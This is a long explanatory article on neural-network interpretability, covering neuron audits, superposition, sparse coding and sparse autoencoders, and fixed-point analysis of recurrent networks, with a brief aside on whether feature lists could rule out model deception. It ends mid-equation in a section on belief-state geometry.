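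Cammarata now argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to a Chinese summary of his essay, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the older method of generating an ideal image for the neuron took shortcuts, and because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs, it tended to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team constrained the method to follow the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what pushed it most strongly in the negative direction. Pointed fox faces, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats activate the neuron, while balls, wheels and round faces push its activation down.

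The negative examples help show what the neuron measures, but InceptionV1's ReLU sets negative values to zero, so later layers never receive them. "V shape" is also a loose description, and someone looking for a theme in a set of photographs will often find one. Testing the neuron on drawn Vs of varying angle, like the arcs used on the curve detectors, would be stricter.

The car circuit was better evidence for superposition, because it seemed to show the network using it. *Zoom In* interpreted the spread of the car feature into dog neurons as a way of storing it among unrelated features for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Using gradients and ablations, his team concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including both cars and dogs. Their output then feeds the circuits for both. If he is right,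 the circuit is much weaker evidence for superposition, because the network would gain little from storing a feature that no later layer retrieves. He also says he knows of no other published circuit with the structure *Zoom In* described.

Two reinterpreted examples couldn't settle the question for a whole network, so Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. He judges 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in the new versions, which kept the same size and training data but added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. This suggests that poor training caused much of the difficulty in interpreting the original layer. It is weaker evidence about what the original neurons were doing, although Cammarata says that when he retrained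 the old architecture and tracked its least legible neurons, they too were coming to respond to related things.

Cammarata then varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. Superposition predicts that a small network will combine unrelated features. He instead found neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. In the most extreme test, which 雷峰网 describes, he cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained from scratch. All ten were interpretable, and one detected curves across the orientations previously split among ten detectors.

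This is the most direct evidence in the essay, but it doesn't rule out the toy model. Elhage and colleagues also tested features that tend to occur together, and found that a network with too few dimensions may merge them into one. Curves at neighbouring angles tend to occur together. A stronger test would examine rare, unrelated features, which the toy model predicts will overlap.

For neurons that still seem to do several things, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing and, during training, comes to respond to related things, then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an image model, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers came to respond to dogs in flower fields and then to broccoli. A long enough chain could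 connect almost any two things, so the explanation would be weak if researchers could only apply it to a finished network. But they can save copies of the network during training and check whether the steps appeared in the predicted order. Even then, someone who wants to know why the neuron is active on a particular image still has to work out whether it is responding to broccoli or flowers.

### Poles, percentages and the critics

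For language models, Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons. In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive, which adds the neuron's output direction to the residual stream, or strongly negative, which subtracts it. The two signs, called poles, can therefore do different jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

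Earlier figures were far lower. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and standards all differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much networks have improved.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is imprecise. It depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and the work on 3b:379 showed that weak activations can't simply be ignored. His tool also missed that the *Titanic* neuron often predicts the word "boat", because it examined only the text before each token.

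The essay drew strong objections. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed much overall. Cammarata has conceded that some readers took his claims too far and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

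Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A label for every neuron leaves out what the neurons pass to each other and why the network produced a particular output. Potts's criticism that the essay is a hunch was fairer in October than it is now, since several groups published measurements in November.

Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one that heavily outweighed the others, though the team accepts that some are polysemantic. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using the description, a second model could distinguish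 passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, but only where the neuron was strongly active.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models are sparser in relative terms and still leave more neurons to account for, which gives Potts's second complaint some support. Goodfire's own figure also left out an "expert" that processes every token. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active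 neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire reported.

Researchers can also study a neuron by its effect on the output instead of by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is simple. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is evidence against a simple version of superposition, in which a neuron shared by cats and cars would push the output towards both whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted half. However, the result depends on the accuracy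 of the tool used to translate a neuron's output into concepts.

Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and that most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable, much as the direction of a monkey's reach was.

Some behaviours need far fewer neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions over ten million prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, measured how much removing neurons changed the model's predictions. Removing the six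 neurons changed them a lot, with a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six and four neurons that are always active, while removing all the other ordinary neurons in those layers, gave a divergence of only 0.053. For this behaviour the useful unit is a small group, which a search through single neurons or a map of the whole population would have missed.

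## Sparse coding: from visual cortex to sparse autoencoders

When a feature is spread over many neurons, researchers usually look for it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The method comes from sparse coding, a theory of why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. This is the most clearly documented of interpretability's borrowings from neuroscience, partly because one of the theory's inventors, Bruno Olshausen, later helped apply it to transformers.

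### A sparse code for natural images

Hubel and Wiesel's recordings did not explain why the visual cortex has cells tuned to the angle of an edge. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that such cells suit the statistics of natural scenes. They assumed that a few items from a fixed set of small pictures, added together in the right amounts, can reproduce any patch of a scene:

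I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

Here I is the list of brightness values in the patch, each φ is one of the small pictures, or templates, and each a is the amount of it. A computer program searched for the templates and amounts that make the following total as small as possible (leaving out a scaling constant):

E = ‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its weight. One of the penalties they tried was the absolute value, |a|. Under this penalty, two templates active at 0.71 each add 1.42, while a single template active at 1 adds 1, even though the squares sum to about 1 in both cases. The penalty therefore favours codes that concentrate activity in a few templates.

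The program alternated between two steps. It first held the templates fixed and adjusted the amounts for one patch until they settled. Each amount went up if its template matched the patch, and down if other active templates already accounted for the same pixels. The penalty on activity pulled each amount towards zero. After every 100 patches, the program changed the templates slightly to reduce the remaining error.

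Olshausen and Field fitted 192 initially random templates to patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches the templates had stabilised, and most were oriented patterns, each confined to a small part of the patch and tuned to one scale. When they mapped each unit's response with spots of light, much as a physiologist would, they got receptive fields like those of simple cells, the edge-preferring cells of the primary visual cortex. The match was only approximate, since the templates were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells.

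Edges emerge because they describe a scene compactly. Pixels along the border of an object tend to change together, so one edge-shaped template can account for a whole row of them. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, instead produces patterns that cover the whole patch. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, and an edge is a relationship among many pixels. Olshausen and Field got identical-looking components from scrambled images that kept the pairwise correlations but had lost their edges.

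Accuracy and sparseness were therefore enough to produce these receptive fields. This does not show that the cortex learns them this way, and the model did not explain other properties of simple cells, including their preference for one direction of movement. A year later, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) used dictionaries with more items than the input has dimensions. Many combinations of items can then reproduce the same input, and the penalty on activity determines which one is chosen. The same ambiguity arises in interpreting neural networks if they represent features in superposition.

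### From word vectors to transformers

Before dictionary learning, the general name for this kind of search, was applied to transformers, several groups had used it on word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older language systems used to represent words. One decomposition of "apple" consists of 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile & IT" and a remainder. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) quotes this example and extends the method to BERT, a transformer with 12 layers that represents each token with 768 numbers. Olshausen co-wrote the paper, as did Yann LeCun, then at Facebook.

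They learned one dictionary for all the layers, because each layer adds to the output of earlier ones. As in the 1996 work, they solved for each code separately, using up to 1,000 small steps. One dictionary item responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left Italy". At the input, its response did not distinguish the verb from other uses of the word. By layer 4, a simple classifier using only this item identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another item responded to unit conversions, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples were unit conversions at layer 6, but 95.5% were at layer 10.

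Yun and colleagues also tested their labels by editing sentences. An item labelled as responding to strings of adjectives had an activation of 9.5 on a rave review of an album, 8.2 when the adjectives were made insulting, 6.2 when they were made neutral, and 0 on a sentence without the pattern. The label was roughly right, though the item seems to respond more strongly to adjectives that express an opinion. The method was attractive because it found patterns like this one and unit conversions without anyone looking for them, whereas a probe can only test for a property the researcher already has in mind.

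### Computing a code in one pass

Two groups published SAEs for language models in the autumn of 2023: Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Both were responding to the toy model of superposition, which gave them a reason to look for an overcomplete dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field for the mathematical problem and describe their approach as similar to Yun's. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) mentions earlier SAEs, from the early 2010s, that learned edges directly from images.

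An SAE keeps the 1996 objective but replaces the search for each code with a small network. In the Anthropic version:

c = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d c + b_d

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ cᵢ

The list x holds the activations of the layer under study. The first line, the encoder, turns x into a longer list of coefficients, c, most of which should be zero. The second line, the decoder, uses c to rebuild the activations as x̂. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the b terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts the weights and offsets together over many activations.

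The sparse code also has a different role in an SAE than it had for Olshausen and Field, who used it to model what cortical cells do. An SAE's input is the activations of artificial neurons instead of photographs, and the sparse code exists only in the SAE, a second network that the researcher trains. Sparse coding's success in explaining simple cells is therefore no evidence that a language model contains the features an SAE learns.

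A small example shows the shortcut's drawback. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The activations are (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the third direction. With λ = 0.2, the code that minimizes the squared error plus the sparsity penalty uses only feature 3, with a coefficient of 1.9 rather than 2 because the penalty shrinks it. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.38, for a total of 0.39. Features 1 and 2 could also reproduce the activations, but the lowest total using only those two is 0.54.

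An encoder could use the same three directions as its weights and subtract 1 from each weighted sum. The weighted sums are 1.6, 1.2 and 2, so the coefficients are 0.6, 0.2 and 1. All three features are active, the reconstruction is (1.4, 0.8), and the total loss is 0.56. Subtracting 1.6 instead would set the coefficients of features 1 and 2 to 0, but it would also reduce that of feature 3 to 0.4.

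Training could find better weights, but no weights would work in every case. The encoder's unit for feature 3 should output zero whenever feature 1 or feature 2 occurs alone, however strongly, so it can't have a positive weight on either neuron or add a positive constant. But then it also outputs zero for (1.6, 1.2). Finding the right code requires comparing the features with one another, but the encoder computes each coefficient separately.

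More generally, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that when two or more features can be active at once, a one-pass encoder must sometimes miss the best code, even when an exact method could recover it. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation.

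Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker encoder deliberately. They had tried several classic methods and found that an SAE scaled to far more data. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model can't access, since its own layers work much like the SAE's encoder. This argument is good for features that the next layer must access in one step, but less convincing for features that the model could extract over several layers. O'Neill and colleagues also report that more flexible encoders found more interpretable features in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

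### What the first SAEs found

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose residual stream has 512 numbers per token. Their main comparison used dictionaries with twice that many features. On average, automated descriptions predicted the activations of SAE features better than those of individual coordinates of the stream, random directions or the components found by two older statistical methods. But this advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the final one. The descriptions of the first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

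The features also affected the model's output in sensible ways. Removing one that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict "s". However, the dictionaries left out a good deal of information. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty when predicting text, from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, focusing on one with 4,096. Their co-author Adam Jermyn rated the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons, so that the result would not depend only on strong examples. The median feature scored 12 on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored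 0. Cammarata's recent audits suggest that neurons in larger models are much easier to interpret than the ones in this study, which would shrink the features' advantage. The audits have less bearing on the residual stream, whose coordinates Cunningham and colleagues found no more interpretable than random directions.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. The neuron that most closely tracked the feature responded to a mixture of languages. Setting the feature to its maximum made the model continue a list of numbers with Arabic script. This is important evidence because the SAE learned only from the layer's activations, not from their effect on the output.

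Replacing the layer with the 4,096-feature reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. A dictionary with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%, but larger dictionaries split features more finely. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, and the 4,096-feature dictionary had three. Bricken and colleagues hoped that this splitting reflected an underlying set of true features. Other laboratories soon applied SAEs to much larger models, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.

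### Random networks, unstable features and frozen dictionaries

An SAE always returns a dictionary, even when there is little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in new passages. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained network.

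A random network has learned nothing about language, so a high score can't show that a feature reflects learning. The structure may come from the text. Each token enters the network as its own fixed list of numbers, and if random layers preserve enough of that list, an SAE can find a feature for the word "cat". Heap and colleagues supported this explanation by giving each token new random numbers every time it appeared, which made scores fall almost to chance.

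The trained networks did differ from the random copies in other ways. The difference in scores was clearer in smaller models. In later layers, the trained networks' features responded to more varied sets of tokens, while the random copies' features mostly responded to one or a few. This agrees with an earlier check by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled their model's weights and found many single-token features but no others they could interpret.

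Another problem is that the dictionary depends on the SAE's random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in initialization, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a close match in the other SAE. With about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With about 32,000 on a smaller Pythia model, 42% were shared, and about 35% of features appeared in only one of nine SAEs. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a single run leaves out interpretable features that another would include. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a list of what the model uses.

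Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a partial defence. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in either nearly all runs or almost none. Removing the recurring features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which often responded to fragments of words. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in each run, even though the individual features differed.

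If this holds generally, much of what changes between runs is unimportant or describes the same thing differently. But the 75% doesn't replace Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because GPT-2 is much smaller than Llama, these dictionaries had only 16,384 features, and Gerasimov and colleagues required a match only in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had less in common, so the SAEs on the largest models may be among the least reproducible.

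Agreement between runs would not prove that an SAE had found the right features. Testing that requires data whose true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They then tested four modern kinds of SAE, each with as many dictionary items as there were features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Olshausen and Field's program had recovered the true features in a similar test on artificial images, but that test had far fewer features per dimension.

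Korznikov and colleagues then turned to Google's Gemma 2 2B, where nobody knows the true features, and compared ordinary SAEs with versions that they had prevented from learning freely. In the best of these, every decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point. Some typical results were:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
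| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "near random" SAEs still had plenty of room to learn. The rule required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a turn of up to 37°. A direction that turns this far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful feature, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Versions with completely fixed random directions did worse on some tests, explaining 58% of the variation and scoring 0.57–0.62 at changing facts. They still matched ordinary SAEs at recognising concepts in one comparison, probably because some of 73,728 random directions will line up with almost any concept.

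Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself. The results in many earlier papers look less impressive beside these baselines. But a handicapped SAE scoring well doesn't imply that an ordinary one has learned nothing, particularly when the handicap is this mild.

### Newer variants and a narrower purpose

Several newer designs change how an SAE enforces sparsity. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero, which avoids the shrinkage from 2 to 1.9 in the earlier example. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs organise the dictionary into levels. Korznikov and colleagues included all three in their artificial test. The design that recovered 43% of the features was TopK, which recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common. But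 Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries varied more between runs than those from older ReLU designs, so the design that best recovers known features may not be the most reproducible on a real model.

Other variants change what an SAE represents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) targets features that tend to oppose each other, which a standard SAE must store as separate entries because its coefficients can't be negative. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) favours transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input and so describe what the layer does as well as what it contains.

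Some defenders want to use SAEs for a different purpose instead of redesigning them. The position paper urges researchers to use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, which is close to what Yun and colleagues wanted in 2021. Discovery requires less of the method, because a dictionary that misses many features can still supply good candidates. A researcher can then test a surprising feature, such as one for a particular kind of base64 text, separately by changing it and watching the output.

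An SAE can't show that a model lacks a particular feature. Cunningham and colleagues described an ambitious hope, "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee that the model won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people. The results on missing and unstable features are strong evidence against using current SAEs this way. One run could miss a deception feature that the next run finds, or the feature could be too rare for either run to find.

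### Back to the brain

Some ideas developed while applying sparse coding to artificial neural networks have also begun to return to neuroscience. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) argues that research on superposition has implications for theories of how brains represent information. It asks why population codes are common in the control of movement but seem rarer in visual areas, and suggests that brains may balance population and sparse codes according to need.

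Researchers have also brought SAEs back to neuroscience. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a TopK SAE to POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. The SAE expands the model's internal representation into a longer list of coefficients and keeps only the largest ones. The aim is to make the model easier to interpret, since a model can predict something well from brain activity without anyone knowing what it has learned.

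A feature found in this way is primarily a feature of the transformer. It might reflect something about the recorded cells, the task the model learned, or only the SAE's initial weights. Researchers could check the last possibility by retraining the SAE from different initial weights, and the first by looking for the same pattern in the original recordings. Applying an SAE directly to the recordings would avoid the intermediate model, but it would be difficult to get enough clean data. Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion noiseless measurements of every neuron in their layer, far more than any experiment on a living brain provides.

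## Low-dimensional dynamics and the geometry of activity

A sparse dictionary describes a network's activity at one moment, but a brain often takes time to reach an answer, and its cells' firing rates change as it does. Neuroscientists who study decisions and movement came to describe this activity as a path. The firing rates of all the recorded cells at one moment form a point in a space of many dimensions, as a layer's activations do, and the point traces this path as the rates change. Because many cells' rates rise and fall together, the path often stays near a curve or surface of only a few dimensions, called a manifold. In Hu and colleagues' history, this view came after population codes. It added the question of how the information in a population changes until other cells can use it.

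### A decision as a path

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues describe an experiment in which two monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers. According to a widely accepted theory, sensory areas filter out the irrelevant property before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

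Single cells were little help in testing this because most responded to a mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice. The team instead combined 1,402 recordings, most from separate sessions, and used principal component analysis to find the 12 patterns of activity that varied most. Within those 12 dimensions, they used regression to find four perpendicular directions, one each for choice, motion, colour and context.

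As a monkey gathered evidence, the path moved gradually along the choice direction. Motion and colour also bent it outwards along their own directions, and the irrelevant property bent it about as much as the relevant one. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore bent the path more than moderate motion it was supposed to judge, yet hardly affected the answer. So the irrelevant motion signal had reached the prefrontal cortex. The evidence on colour was less clear, because one monkey's colour signal looked much like its choice signal, as early filtering would predict.

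The recordings didn't explain why the same input moved the path towards a choice in one context and not in the other. To find a possible mechanism, the team trained a recurrent neural network (RNN) on a similar task. An RNN has a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it at each time step using the same rule. The team trained the network to produce the correct answer at the end of each trial without specifying how, and the paths of its hidden state came to resemble the monkeys' in most respects. The researchers could then examine the network's update rule directly, using a method David Sussillo had developed with Omri Barak.

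### Finding where a network stands still

*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) starts with an equation for how a network's state changes, ẋ = F(x), where x is the state and ẋ is its velocity. A fixed point is a state where the velocity is zero. Near a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost like a linear system, which is much easier to analyse.

Running a network forwards finds only stable fixed points, which attract nearby states. It misses saddles, which attract states from some directions and push them away in others. Sussillo and Barak therefore search with a speed function:

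q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

The quantity q is half the squared speed, so it is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. They start from many states that the network visits while doing its task and use an optimiser to adjust each one until q stops falling. The optimiser doesn't have to follow the network's own motion, so it can stop at a saddle.

The next step is to linearise the motion near each solution. A small displacement δ from a fixed point changes at a rate of approximately Jδ, where the Jacobian J is a matrix describing how each component of the velocity responds to each component of the state. The eigenvectors of J are directions in which a displacement grows or shrinks without turning, and their eigenvalues give the rates. The displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue is negative, grows if it is positive, and persists if it is near zero. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the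 displacement rotates.

Sussillo and Barak give an example with two dimensions:

ẋ₁ = (1 − x₁²)x₂

ẋ₂ = x₁/2 − x₂

The velocity is zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). At the last two points both eigenvalues are −1, so the state returns after any small push. At (0, 0) the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. In one unit of time, a small displacement along the first eigenvector grows by 44%, while one along the second shrinks by three quarters. Nearby states therefore approach this saddle point along the second eigenvector and leave along the first, towards one of the two stable points.

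Their larger example is a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Each bit has its own input, which occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and its own output, which must hold the sign of that input's latest pulse regardless of the other inputs. There are 2³ = 8 possible memories. Starting from 600 states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the paths leaving each one led to memories on either side.

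To check whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak took one memory and varied the size of the pulse that should flip its first bit. As the pulse got larger, the state passed closer to a saddle and finally crossed over to the new memory. This is good causal evidence that the network used a saddle for that transition. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, which shows that training can produce structure nobody designed.

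A network can store information in a state that drifts slowly. Sussillo and Barak trained another network to output the average of its last two inputs, and it stored the two values on a sheet of points where the state moved very slowly. Only two were true fixed points, but the drift was negligible over the length of a trial. The search can therefore also accept points where q is small but not zero. They warned that all their tasks were deliberately simple and that the method might not work on harder ones.

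In the network trained on the monkeys' task, the fixed points formed a line in each context. At each point, the eigenvalue in the direction of the line was close to zero and the rest were strongly negative, which made the line a line attractor. The state keeps its position along the line, which represents the evidence accumulated so far, and returns quickly to the line if pushed off it.

The direction in which the state returns to the line explains how the network ignored irrelevant evidence. Suppose the line is horizontal and an input pushes the state by (1, 1), one unit along the line and one unit away from it. If displacements decay along the direction (1, 1), the state goes back to where it started and the input has no lasting effect. If they decay along (1, −1), the same push leaves the state on the line two units from its starting point. Mante and colleagues found that context changed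 the direction of return in this way, cancelling the irrelevant input and strengthening the relevant one.

They tested this by sending brief pulses into the artificial network, but in the monkeys they only recorded activity. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani later fitted models directly to the monkeys' activity in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (2024). A model whose internal dynamics changed with context fitted the recordings well, but so did one whose inputs changed subtly with context. The trained network therefore provides a plausible mechanism, but the recordings don't show that the brain uses it.

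### A line attractor for reviews

Sussillo later joined Google Brain and helped apply the method to language, a clear case of borrowing from neuroscience. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of RNN to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM, a type of RNN designed to keep information for longer, trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three dimensions captured about 90% of the variation in its hidden state, far fewer than were needed for an untrained network.

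The team found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay close to a line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the network's state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. The network's final classification depended on the state's position along this line. When the team started the network from a randomly chosen state it had visited before and gave it no more words, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

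An RNN that reads text updates its state once per token. Each update multiplies a displacement by the eigenvalue λ, so the displacement persists if λ = 1. The time constant, |1/ln|λ||, gives the length of the memory in tokens. It is about 100 for λ = 0.99 and 1.4 for λ = 0.5. In the Yelp network, the slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of around 100. The average review was about 175 words long, so only a few directions could carry information from the first sentence to the last.

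The line attractor amounts to a running count of positive and negative words. A simple classifier that ignores word order got 93.4% of the Yelp reviews right, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, so counting probably accounts for most of the network's accuracy. On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier beat all four RNNs. But a count can't explain how a network handles "not bad", and Maheswaranathan and colleagues left that question open.

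*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used an artificial task in which "not" reversed the meaning of the next four words and "extremely" strengthened only the next word. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with other directions of activity in which the effects of "not" and "extremely" faded faster. The same kind of analysis could therefore identify short-lived context as well as a lasting total of sentiment.

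The linear account is an approximation. It predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of around 10%, and the errors built up over a review until the linearised network classified much worse than the original. Researchers still use the method on RNNs. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how the line generalises to more than two categories. Three categories give a triangle, and N categories give a shape of N − 1 dimensions.

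### Why transformers are different

Each token in a transformer has its own state, and if layers are treated as time steps, the rule for updating that state changes at every step because each layer has its own weights. Layer 11 can change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged, and the process ends after a set number of layers whether or not the state has settled. The update also depends on other tokens, whose activations the attention heads read. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) therefore treats each token's path through the layers as a "controlled" system, driven partly from outside.

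Treating tokens as time steps has a different problem, which is that a transformer has no single state that would settle at a fixed point while it holds something in memory. An RNN must store all its information about earlier tokens in a hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps activations for every earlier token, so its record grows with the text.

Principal component analysis requires only a collection of activations, and regression also requires a label for each one. Neither requires an update rule, so researchers could use them to study the shape of a transformer's activity as easily as an RNN's, without first deciding what counts as time in a transformer. But a shape can be present in the activations without affecting what the model does, so researchers have to test its causal role separately.

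### Belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted the geometry of activations in the residual stream before looking for it. Adam Shai came from neuroscience, but they based the prediction on computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems.

One of their examples is a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts in the middle doesn't know which of the three comes next, so each has a probability of 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, because the random digit is a 1 only half the time. The next digit is therefore the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, it must be the random digit, so the observer knows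 that a 0 comes next.

The general rule for updating these beliefs is:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

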